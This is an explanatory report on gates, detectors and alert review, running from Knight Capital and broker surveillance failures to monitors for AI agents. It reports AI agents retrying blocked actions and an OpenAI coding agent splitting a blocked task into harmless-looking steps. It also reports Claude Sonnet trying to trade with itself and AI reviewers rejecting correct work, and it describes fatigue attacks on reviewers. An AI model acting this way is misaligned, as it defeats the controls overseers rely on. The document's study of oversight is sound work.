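Knight used a program called SMARS to split each client order into smaller orders and send them to exchanges. SMARS contained an old feature, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the client's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

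In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending a group of employees emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

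When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had traded enough because its count no longer worked. SMARS turned 212 client orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

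Knight's gates came too early to catch the error. Several systems checked client orders before they reached SMARS, and those 212 orders were fine. The error arose inside SMARS, and Knight had no adequate check on the orders that came out. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A gate can only catch errors that arise before it, so the most useful place for one is immediately before the action takes effect.

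The unwanted shares built up in an account with a position limit of $2 million. If they did so at an even rate, the account passed that limit within the first second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. When the market opened, senior staff noticed the growing positions on a monitoring screen called PMON, which did not display the limits, raised no alerts and fell behind when volume was high. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares had come from.

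SMARS stayed connected to the market while Knight's technology staff looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which caused Power Peg to start on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A kill switch would have helped little without such a procedure, because the staff still believed they could repair the fault.

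Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In its compliance reviews, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

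According to the SEC, either a simple second check of the installation or a procedure for handling the emails could have prevented the disaster. Knight paid $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the agency's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### Why limits suit gates and intent suits detectors

Deciding to stop SMARS did not require understanding why it was trading. A $2 million position limit is a crude rule, but a computer can check the size of a position immediately.

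Spoofing is harder to block because the trader's intention becomes visible only later, if at all. An honest investor who wants 9,000 shares could send the same three buy orders for 3,000 shares each that the spoofer sends. A gate would have to accept or reject both traders' orders, but a detector can wait for the spoofer's sale and cancellations. Insider dealing is harder still to block, because the news that made the employee's purchase look suspicious came out nine days later.

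RTS 6 makes a similar division. Its recitals, in the version the Commission adopted in 2016 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016*), state that different types of risk need different types of control. They assign checks before submission to catch erroneous orders, and surveillance systems that raise alerts by the following day to detect market abuse.

A gate can still reduce offences that depend on intent by limiting what everyone may do. A bank advising on a takeover can put the target company on a restricted list, and its gate will then reject orders from the staff concerned, whatever their motives. A cap on the total size of an account's waiting orders would limit how far a spoofer could mislead others, but it would also restrict honest traders who place large orders.

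A detector can work as fast as a gate only if a computer also carries out the response. Software can raise an alert as soon as a trade happens, but a person then has to review it. In A-Team Insight's *Real-Time Surveillance is Still a Misnomer, but AI is Shortening the Window*, Jason Shiu of the asset manager Vanguard doubted that real-time surveillance was yet practical. Justin Nathan, head of surveillance at DimeTrades, said that many firms "would be glad to reach T+10", meaning a review ten days after the trade. Both were speaking from experience at a conference and gave no survey figures. Knight's staff were watching live and still could not respond quickly enough.

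### TradeGauntlet: two AI models under the same gates

In *TradeGauntlet* (November 2026), Nandi, Bose and colleagues measured how gates and detectors affect AI agents that trade. They built a simulated order book and ran 1,680 sessions in it, 1,440 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each 12-minute session, the model received the state of the market once a minute and replied with orders. Its task was either to buy 40 lots (fixed batches of shares) or to act as a market maker. Some prompts included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

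The simpler gate rejected orders that were more than twice the usual depth, that would occupy a third price level on one side of the book, or that would trade against the account's own waiting orders. The stricter gate, called the aggregate gate, also capped the account's total waiting orders on each side at twice the usual depth. Separate detectors checked for spoofing, layering and wash trades.

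Neither model set off an alert on the buying task, but the stricter gate made Haiku complete about 5 percentage points less of the order. As market makers, both models set off some alerts, all for trading with themselves.

| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | none | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
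| Sonnet, with reminder | none | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | none | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | none | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The gate eliminated the alerts but reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Most of this reduction was unrelated to self-trading. Of the gate's 89 rejections of Sonnet's orders, 63 were for quoting at too many prices, which honest market makers often do. Only 16 were for orders that would have traded with Sonnet's own, and nine were for exceeding the total cap. Self-trade prevention alone might have eliminated the alerts with less lost trading, but Nandi and colleagues did not test this.

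The reminder cut Sonnet's alerts with no detectable loss of trading. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which reduced its trading by 2.8 lots per session with no detectable benefit. A firm that tested the reminder on only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### When zero alerts are guaranteed

The table shows zeros because no alert was possible with the gate in place. The alerts without a gate were all for wash trades, and the gate rejects every order that could produce one. The zeros are therefore not evidence that the models behaved well, or that the detectors checked them and found nothing.

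Nandi and colleagues prove a similar result for order size. Suppose the gate caps an account's waiting orders on one side at m times the usual depth. The detector raises an alert if, at the moment of a trade on the other side, a group of orders that the account later cancels totals at least k times the usual depth. If m is less than k, the detector can never raise that alert.

Suppose the usual depth is 1,500 shares, m = 2 and k = 3. The gate then allows a total of at most 3,000 shares, and the detector can't flag a total below 4,500. The gate accepts the spoofer's first order for 3,000 shares and rejects the other two. The spoofer can still sell shares and then cancel the first order, and the detector will miss it because the total never exceeds 3,000.

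The proof also has to allow for changes in usual depth, so let D be the greatest usual depth at the time any order in the group arrived. When the last of these orders arrived, the gate checked that the total, including that order, was at most m times the usual depth at that moment, and therefore at most m × D. The orders could then only shrink, as parts of them traded or the account cancelled them. So the total at the moment of the trade is at most m × D, which is less than the k × D that the detector requires.

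The argument doesn't depend on the trader or on how well the detector works. The number of alerts would still be zero if the detector were deleted. To test the detector, a firm has to give it orders that have not passed through the gate, for example in a simulator. The firm should look at the gate's rejections to learn about the agent. Sonnet's 16 blocked orders show that it was still trying to trade with itself.

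### What the search found

Nandi and colleagues also tested the detectors against trading designed to avoid them. A computer search found 24 trading patterns that would benefit from misleading the simulated market without raising an alert, and the researchers ran each one in 100 new sessions. They ran the detectors on scripted legitimate traders too.

| Detector | Searched sessions caught | Large market maker's sessions flagged | Other legitimate sessions flagged |
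|---|---|---|---|
| Written conduct rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Ratio of orders to trades | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Learned detector | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |

The search was set up to avoid the written rules, so their failure is not surprising. The learned detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because its training data included similar patterns. Its false alarms fell on one type of honest trader, a large market maker that often replaces its quotes.

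Tighter gates also restrict honest traders. A cap equal to the usual depth shut out the larger market makers almost entirely. In hour-long sessions, the stricter gate combined with a limit on frequent cancellation cut the large market maker's trading from an average of 301 lots to 74.

It is uncertain how much manipulation the gates prevent. The cap removed a scripted trader's entire benefit from moving the price under one assumption about how prices respond to waiting orders, but removed none of it when prices were slightly more sensitive to those orders. The simulator tested only one account and one instrument, and the researchers designed the strategies, rules and detectors themselves. On real price movements from June 2012, patterns found with no gate set off the written rules in 16 to 23 of 30 periods, but a new search reduced this to three or four.

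The results for AI agents come from two models by one company, and unreadable replies left 7 to 8% of their sessions incomplete. When the researchers asked Sonnet to take over the search for evasive patterns, it refused in all 240 rounds. These refusals are one model's response to one prompt, and they don't limit what a person or an ordinary search program could find.

### Which agent actions need a gate?

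For an AI agent, the case for a gate depends largely on whether someone can undo the action.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | What a gate can check | What a detector has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file with a saved history | Yes | The agent's permission | Whether the edit sabotages the program |
| Delete a database | Only from a backup | Whether customers use it and a backup exists | Whether the task required the deletion |
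| Pay an invoice | Sometimes | The amount and the payee | Whether the agent knew the invoice was false |
| Email someone outside the company | No | The recipient's address | Whether the message misleads them |

OpenAI's internal monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end. That is probably quick enough for the edited file, but it is much too slow for the email.

As a rough rule, blocking is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, where p is the probability that an action is harmful, given the facts a gate can check, H is the harm that a later alert could not reverse, and C is the cost of stopping a harmless action. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is harmful, the lost data would cost £500,000 and asking a person for approval costs £20. The expected harm is £500 per deletion, so the developer should block deletions until somebody approves them. For a file edit that is equally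 likely to be harmful but that someone can reverse for £100, the expected harm is only £0.10, so a detector is the better choice.

C should include the delay the gate adds. If an AI judge takes three seconds to check each action, an agent that takes 200 actions will wait ten minutes in total. A simple rule is much faster, but it can block a lot of harmless work if the developer chooses the wrong condition.

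### How often gates stop harmless actions

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures this for agents that manage computer systems. An agent reads information and plans an action, but the information may change before the agent acts. For example, an agent might read that a saved copy of some data has passed validation and is ready for release. Releasing the copy becomes unsafe if the validation result then changes to "failed", but remains safe if only an audit field in the same record changes.

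The researchers compared three gates, which they call commit guards, on 16 types of operation in a real database system. They timed the changes to arrive just before the agent acted. With no guard, 45.5% of all test actions had unsafe results.

| The guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Unsafe actions allowed, anticipated hazards | Unanticipated hazards missed | Median time |
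|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% | 2 of 5 | 0.13 ms |
| The record has changed | 80% | 0% | 2 of 5 | 0.10 ms |
| A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 | 0.19 ms |

The third guard works well only against hazards that someone has written down. One of the five hazards was an approval that expired after the agent read it. The guard had no condition about expiry, so it allowed the action every time. The blunter guards caught this case because the record had changed, without any information about why. A developer who can list the dangers of an action should probably check for them directly, and use a blunter guard where the list is likely to be incomplete and a mistake would be permanent.

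The researchers fixed the mix of changes, so the 80% and 100% figures are not forecasts for ordinary use. But excessive blocking also occurs outside this experiment. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which general monitoring rules flagged about 70% of attacks on agents but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

The record-based guard also became less safe when it relied on the agent for information. It needs the version number of the record that the agent originally read. When the guard took this number from the agent's proposal, it allowed unsafe actions in 4.9% of decisions, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the changed record's version. When the system kept the number itself, the guard allowed no unsafe actions. The US market access rule addresses a related weakness by requiring brokers to control their own checks.

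Blocking an action doesn't necessarily stop the agent from trying again. When no retry was safe, small models still retried after 48.2% of blocks if the error message reported only that the record's version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy. This fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave its current value. More capable agents may respond differently, and they may also be better at getting around a block. OpenAI's coding agent, for example, split a blocked task into steps that looked harmless. Developers should therefore send the gate's rejections to a detector. A single blocked deletion may only mean that the agent had outdated information, but a person should review nine attempts at the same deletion by different methods.

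## Why are most alerts false, and what does that do to the people who review them?

Almost all of a detector's alerts will be false if the conduct it looks for is rare enough, even if the detector rarely makes mistakes.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a company's AI agents take 10 million actions a day, and 10 of them are prohibited. The base rate, the share of all actions that are prohibited, is one in a million. The company's detector has a recall of 90%, so it flags 9 of the 10 prohibited actions. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags one in every 1,000 permitted actions, or about 10,000 a day. The detector's precision, the share of its alerts that concern prohibited actions, is therefore about 9 in 10,009, or 0.09%.

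In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

As shares of all actions, true alerts are r × b and false alerts are f × (1 − b). Half of all alerts are true when these two shares are equal. In the example, that requires f to be 0.9 × 0.000001 / 0.999999, or about 9 in 10 million, which is about 1,100 times lower than the detector's current false-positive rate.

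| False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 9 in 10 million | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Better recall would barely change these percentages, because even perfect recall would add only one true alert a day. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the alerts in the first row of the table would keep 104 people busy for a day, compared with one person for those in the third row.

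A false-positive rate means little unless it is clear whether it is measured per action or per run. Suppose each agent run contains 200 actions, so that the company has 50,000 runs a day. If each harmless action has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alert, and false alerts are independent, a harmless run has an 18% chance of raising at least one. The developer could truthfully describe the same detector as wrong about 0.1% of harmless actions or 18% of harmless runs.

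### What regulators' figures show

Nobody knows the real base rate of manipulation or insider dealing, so nobody can calculate a surveillance system's precision this way. A regulator can, however, count how many of its alerts lead to further action.

The best published alert counts come from Australia and are more than a decade old. In August 2010 the national markets regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), took over real-time surveillance from the main stock exchange. In the first five months, ASIC counted 28,512 alerts; 91 matters needed further consideration, and 17 went to formal investigation. It then published similar figures every half-year.

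| Period | Alerts | Matters considered further | Referred for investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2010 | 28,512 | 91 | 17 |
| January to June 2011 | 23,494 | 121 | 35 |
| July to December 2011 | 20,029 | 131 | 23 |
| January to June 2012 | 22,225 | 114 | 36 |
| January to June 2013 | 20,938 | 94 | 25 |
| July to December 2013 | 19,255 | 102 | 31 |
| January to June 2014 | 17,091 | 122 | 21 |

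Over these seven periods, there was one matter for every 196 alerts and one referral for every 806. If each matter began with a single alert and all the remaining alerts were false, the false alert rate was 99.5%.

Neither assumption is safe. One scheme can raise dozens of alerts, and ASIC (2013) also received complaints from the public and reports from brokers, which may have started some of the matters. Staff may also have wrongly closed alerts about real misconduct. A referral is still only a suspicion, so some referred alerts may have been false too. Other alerts were useful without leading to a referral. In the first half of 2012, ASIC (2012) raised concerns directly with market participants on 14 occasions, including about trading algorithms that might disrupt the market. In Finance Magnates' *ASIC Releases Sixth Supervision Report*, the regulator describes its alerts as "indicators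 of unusual trading activity", and by that standard an alert on an unusual but legal trade isn't a mistake.

The figures suggest that calibration can remove many false alerts without reducing the number of matters considered further. In the second half of 2011, ASIC adjusted its settings to eliminate false positives and credited this with a drop of more than 3,000 alerts. Between the 2010 figures and ASIC's figures for the first half of 2014, alerts halved from about 5,700 a month to 2,850, while the number of matters considered further rose slightly, from 18 a month to 20. Trading conditions also affect the number of alerts, so calibration may not explain the whole drop. The figures also don't rule out that the new settings missed misconduct that the old ones would have flagged.

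Referrals followed no steady trend. ASIC referred 35 matters in the first half of 2011, including 17 about possible insider trading and six about manipulation. In the second half of 2013 it referred 31, or about one for every 620 alerts, which was much the same rate as in the first half of 2012.

This is weak evidence about a whole industry. It covers one regulator in one country. That regulator could see whole markets, and its software predated the current generation of AI models. A broker's alerts could be better or worse. Brokers have little reason to publish their figures, and one of the most detailed accounts of a broker's alerts exists because the broker got into trouble.

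### Velocity Clearing

Velocity Clearing is a broker in Hazlet, New Jersey, with about 120 registered staff in five branches, according to MIAX Pearl's *Letter of Consent* (2025). MIAX Pearl is one of twelve US exchanges that joined FINRA in penalising the firm in September 2025. Velocity agreed to pay them $1 million in total, without admitting or denying the findings.

*Disciplinary Decision* (2025), from Cboe, another of the exchanges, reports that Velocity's surveillance system produced nearly 150,000 alerts from December 2019 to June 2023. That is roughly 165 alerts a day over about 900 working days. More than 100,000 of the alerts were for spoofing or for cross trades, in which a broker matches a buy order and a sell order from its own clients.

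For part of that time, one person reviewed the alerts alongside other duties. The firm later added compliance staff, but FINRA found that it still had too few, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine*. The reviewers had no training or written guidance on how to review an alert. Velocity's procedures did not cover what information to consider, how to assess a trader's explanation, whether it mattered that one customer had triggered hundreds of alerts, how to record a decision or when to escalate.

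Velocity closed more than 147,000 of the alerts, or 98%, without investigating the trading. It closed about a third on the day they opened, and staff often closed hundreds or thousands in a day. No supervisor checked the closed alerts, and some alerts received no response.

Avoiding this part of the failure would have taken fairly little reviewer time. At five minutes each, 165 alerts take about 14 hours, so two full-time reviewers could have looked at every one. Five minutes is long enough to notice that the same customer keeps appearing, though too short for a proper investigation.

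The system could also detect prearranged trading, in which two parties secretly agree on a trade and then enter matching orders so that the trade looks like ordinary market activity. Velocity left this function off for three years, during which other brokers asked about possible prearranged trading by more than 40 of its customers. After Velocity switched it on in December 2022, the function produced more than 10,000 alerts in about two months, and Velocity reviewed none of them. That was around 240 alerts per working day, more than the whole system had averaged.

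Velocity replaced the system in July 2023, and the new one has produced about 15.2 million alerts. That is about 38,000 per working day if the count runs to early 2025, or about 27,000 if it runs to the settlement in September 2025. Either way, an alert arrived roughly every second of an eight-hour day. Reviewing each for five minutes would have taken 280 to 400 full-time staff, and the firm had 120 registered staff in all.

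FINRA (2025) found that Velocity closed nearly all of these alerts without investigation or action, and that over 5.2 million remained unreviewed in early 2025. Presumably, the firm had closed many of the unreviewed alerts. FINRA gave no reason for the jump in volume. Manipulation by customers is unlikely to have increased at least 160-fold when the software changed, so the new system probably had much looser settings or counted alerts differently. Velocity needed to find out what its new alerts were measuring and change them, because it could not realistically have hired enough people to review them all.

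FINRA's surveillance across markets, not Velocity's, led to the case. Velocity had to pay the fine and hire an independent consultant to review its surveillance and training, with a follow-up review within a year.

### How false alerts affect reviewers

People who see many false alerts tend to respond to later ones less often or less carefully. This is called alert fatigue, and it comes partly from tiredness and partly from a reasonable reaction to the odds. In the example of 10,009 alerts, a reviewer who closed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time.

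In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied how students responded to alarms while doing another task. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, depending on the group. About 90% of the students responded at a rate close to the share of alarms that were true. Most of the others responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

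People also overlook rare things even when they are looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in 10 contained a tool, and 30% when one in 100 did. When tools were rare, the volunteers got used to answering "no" and gave up the search sooner.

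People may miss rare targets partly out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Many participants had apparently noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. A firm could give reviewers the same chance at almost no cost by making alerts easy to reopen.

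An analyst replaying an order book has more time and context than a student looking at a picture, so these percentages may not carry over. But they show how reviewers' errors can cancel out the benefit of a detector's high recall. If reviewers missed 30% of the 9 true alerts in the example, about 6 of the 10 prohibited actions would reach an investigator. Suppose a stricter detector found only 8 of the 10, but half of its alerts were true and reviewers missed 7% of the true ones. Between 7 and 8 prohibited actions would then reach an investigator, so the company would catch more misconduct with the stricter detector, even though it flags fewer of the prohibited actions.

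Overloaded reviewers also develop shortcuts. At SpeedRoute, for instance, staff closed spoofing alerts because the security had been in the news. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the FCA has found firms that escalated insider dealing alerts only if there was an obvious link between the client and either the company or the source of the information. The lack of an obvious link is not enough to justify closing an alert, since a tip can reach a client through a friend unknown to the broker.

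### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents whose actions need a person's approval. An AI model scored the risk of each of 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting a folder or installing a package. A program then sent every action above a chosen score to a reviewer.

Turan simulated the reviewer with a formula. It made no mistakes in its first C reviews, and then its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With C set at 25, it would be 50% reliable after 50 reviews and reach the minimum after 65. Turan varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer and measured how many dangerous ones got through, either because the program never escalated them or because the reviewer approved them after its reliability had fallen.

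| Reviews before reliability falls (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through if everything was escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, the reviewer stopped more dangerous actions when it had fewer to review. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it doesn't show how quickly real people would tire. The percentages also depend on an unusual set of actions, since 83 of the 125 were dangerous or needed approval. In ordinary use, where nearly all actions are harmless, the safest share to escalate would presumably be far lower than 64%.

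An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation with C set to 25, a cautious policy that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time when the attacker used 50 routine actions. A policy that escalated 26% stopped the attack until the attacker used about 100. With about 250, the attack succeeded roughly 80% of the time under either policy.

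Turan also had an AI model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic one labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more closely, but where they disagree, whether an alert counts as a false positive depends partly on who reviews it.

### Ranking, severity tiers and sampling

The simplest remedy is to review the most suspicious alerts first, instead of reviewing alerts in the order they arrive. Suppose the company with 10,009 alerts a day has one reviewer, who reads 100 of them. The reviewer would see a true alert about once every 11 days if they read alerts in order of arrival. If ranking placed half of the true alerts in the top 100, the reviewer would see four or five a day.

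Real rankings may not be that good. Advani's small classifier ranked about half of the false successes in the most suspicious 5% of trajectories. Here, 5% would be 500 alerts, or work for about five people. Advani's problem was also easier, because false successes were much more common.

Grouping alerts by account can improve the ranking and shorten the queue, because a reviewer can deal with forty alerts about one trader together. Velocity's procedures didn't account for the number of alerts per account, and SpeedRoute used that number badly, discarding alerts unless a client had triggered several in one security. A firm should move accounts with many alerts up the queue, but it shouldn't dismiss an alert just because the account has few.

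Severity tiers rank alerts partly by possible harm. An agent's attempt to delete a customer database might need someone's attention within minutes, while an unexplained search through old files could wait for a weekly review. But software assigns the tiers before anyone has investigated, so a spoofer who always uses small orders could stay in the lowest tier indefinitely. Repeated minor alerts about the same account or agent should therefore move up a tier.

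None of these methods shows how much misconduct falls below the alert threshold. A firm can estimate this by having people review a random sample of activity that nearly raised an alert. Suppose 100,000 actions fell just short, and reviewers find one prohibited action in a sample of 200. The best estimate is that 500 of the 100,000 were prohibited, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 to 2,750. Even if reviewers found none in the sample, there could be up to about 1,500 in the 100,000. A sample of 200 can therefore reveal a badly chosen threshold, but it is too small to confirm that a threshold is good. Sampling just below the threshold is still more efficient than sampling all activity if the detector's scores are at all related to misconduct.

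### Cheap screening before costly review

A company can also run two imperfect checks in sequence. Suppose a quick rule flags 95% of prohibited actions and 1% of permitted ones. From 10 million actions, it would flag about 100,000, far too many for people to review. An AI model then reads those 100,000 and keeps 95% of the prohibited actions and 1% of the permitted ones. That leaves about 1,000 false alerts and 9 true ones. Recall is still 90%, with a tenth as many false alerts as in the original example.

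This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If a harmless command triggers the rule because it contains the word "password", the AI model may flag it for the same reason. The model would then keep more than 1% of the false alerts. It also never receives anything the rule doesn't flag.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested this arrangement on recorded agent runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office tasks in which an agent may do something harmful. Rules selected actions or sequences of actions, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then examined each selected action along with the records leading up to it. The monitor flagged a run if the model classified one action as malicious or three as suspicious.

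Another AI process had rewritten the rules and the model's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed harm and false alarms. The final test had 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones.

| What the AI model examined | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Examinations per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
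| Actions chosen by the improved rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that an AI model processes, and they largely determine its cost. The improved rules cut token use by 69% but missed about one more unsafe run in every eleven. False positives fell from eight runs to four, which could easily be chance. On a separate set of 33 safe runs, the improved rules flagged 24.2%, twice as many as the original rules.

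Ten unsafe runs raised an alert only when the model examined every action. In five, the rules had skipped the important action. Two of the skipped actions were clicks in a web browser, which the record identified only by the number of the page element, so the rules could not detect what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the model examined the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

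Some detections were also accidental. Anthropic's safety system sometimes refused to process a record because it contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alert. Of the 59 unsafe runs that the improved version flagged, 14 depended entirely on refusals. Without them, the detection rate could have been as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as an alert is sensible in practice, but a detector that relies on another company's filter could miss more unsafe runs when that company changes the filter.

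More than half of the runs in this test were unsafe, so 94% of the improved version's alerts were true. With the same error rates, a company with 50,000 runs a day, five of them unsafe, would get three or four true alerts and about 2,950 false ones, a precision of 0.12%. By comparison, OpenAI's teams received six or seven alerts of moderate severity a day. Most companies using an AI check with these error rates would still need to rank its alerts or check them again before people saw them.

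### When an AI reviewer is too suspicious

An AI model that judges each alert separately is attractive for triage because it doesn't get tired during a shift. But it can make the same mistake thousands of times, and its detection rate may be high only because it flags almost everything.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separated these possibilities by asking five AI models to check restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half were correct, and the rest broke exactly one requirement. The models also saw customer reviews, and whenever a recommendation was wrong, one of the reviews revealed the error.

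The researchers varied how much the assistant wrote about its own work. At one extreme, the reviewing model saw only the recommendation. At the other, it also saw a step-by-step account in which the assistant claimed to have verified the requirements, including the broken one, if there was one. The accounts came from a template and contained no new evidence.

Chen and colleagues found that longer accounts from the assistant made some models reject more correct recommendations. Across all five models, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the longest. The models caught more than 99% of errors whatever the assistant wrote, although Chen and colleagues had expected that a confident account might make them miss errors. The models could still tell good recommendations from bad ones about as well as before, but their threshold for accepting one was higher.

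In the experiment's main condition, the customer reviews did not identify the restaurant they described. This was the stated reason for about 60% of the models' false alarms. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated that reason and reduced false alarms, but false alarms still rose as the accounts became longer.

| Reviewing model | False alarms, no account | False alarms, longest account | Longest account, restaurants named |
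|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 37% | 58% | 30% |

False alarms rose much less for two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and these increases could be due to chance. Qwen3-Next's average confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9), so a company could not have filtered out the false alarms by ignoring low-confidence verdicts.

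The longest accounts did slightly reduce missed errors. But Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, a detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one recommendation in 100 were bad, a missed error would have to be about 1,500 times as harmful, assuming the same error rates.

The experiment used only 19 tasks, and the evidence of an error was always plainly visible, so it doesn't show how well these models would detect an agent that was hiding something. A detailed record might be essential in that case. But the experiment does give developers a reason to test an AI reviewer on many harmless cases, with the same kind of records it will review in use. They should also label each piece of evidence with the file, account or action it concerns.

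### Why staffing shouldn't set the threshold

If a firm raises its alert threshold until its two reviewers can read every alert, the threshold depends on the number of reviewers rather than on how harmful the conduct is. If one reviewer left, the firm would have to raise the threshold again and stop flagging some conduct it had considered suspicious a month earlier. Trading volume can also double during a crisis, and a firm that kept the number of alerts constant would then miss conduct it would flag on a quiet day.

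Staff time is still limited, and reviewers with too many alerts may review them less well than reviewers with fewer. But a firm can limit what its reviewers read without changing what it records. Suppose the threshold that suits the risk produces 1,000 alerts a day and the staff can read 200. They could read the 170 most suspicious and a random 30 of the others, and leave 800 on record as unread. Managers could use the random 30 to estimate roughly what the firm was missing, and the 800 to decide whether to hire more people or improve the detector. If the firm instead raised the threshold until only 200 alerts remained, the reviewers would be just as busy, but the firm would have no record of the other 800.

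## How can surveillance stop working without anyone noticing?

A broken surveillance system can go unnoticed because it may raise no alerts, just like a working system when nobody is breaking the rules. In *Market Watch 79*, the FCA reports that firms have set up alerts wrongly, introduced bugs while changing them, or failed to supply all the data they needed. Some firms found the fault within weeks and others after several months, but in extreme cases it took two years or more.

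### Three firms that trusted their alerts

The FCA describes three of these firms without naming them. Firm A bought a new surveillance system from another company. Its insider dealing alert required both a significant price move and a news story. Firm A started using the system without the necessary testing and didn't notice that the news feed was switched off.

For the employee who bought 500 shares before the £13 takeover bid, the jump to £12.80 would have met the first condition, but the system had no news stories, so nothing could meet the second. The alert could not trigger for anyone for more than three years. Firm A found out only when the FCA asked about suspicious trading that the firm had not reported.

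If the alert had required only one of the two conditions, it would have kept working on price moves alone. It would have caught more insider dealing, but the missing feed would have been harder to notice because alerts would still have arrived. Something similar happened at the other two firms.

Firm B wrote its own alert for insider dealing in corporate bonds. The alert was supposed to trigger if a bond's price moved by a set percentage within a set period after a trade. Because of a coding mistake, it triggered only if the firm also traded the bond on the day the price moved. If a client bought a bond on Monday and the price jumped on Wednesday, the alert would not trigger unless the firm also traded that bond on Wednesday.

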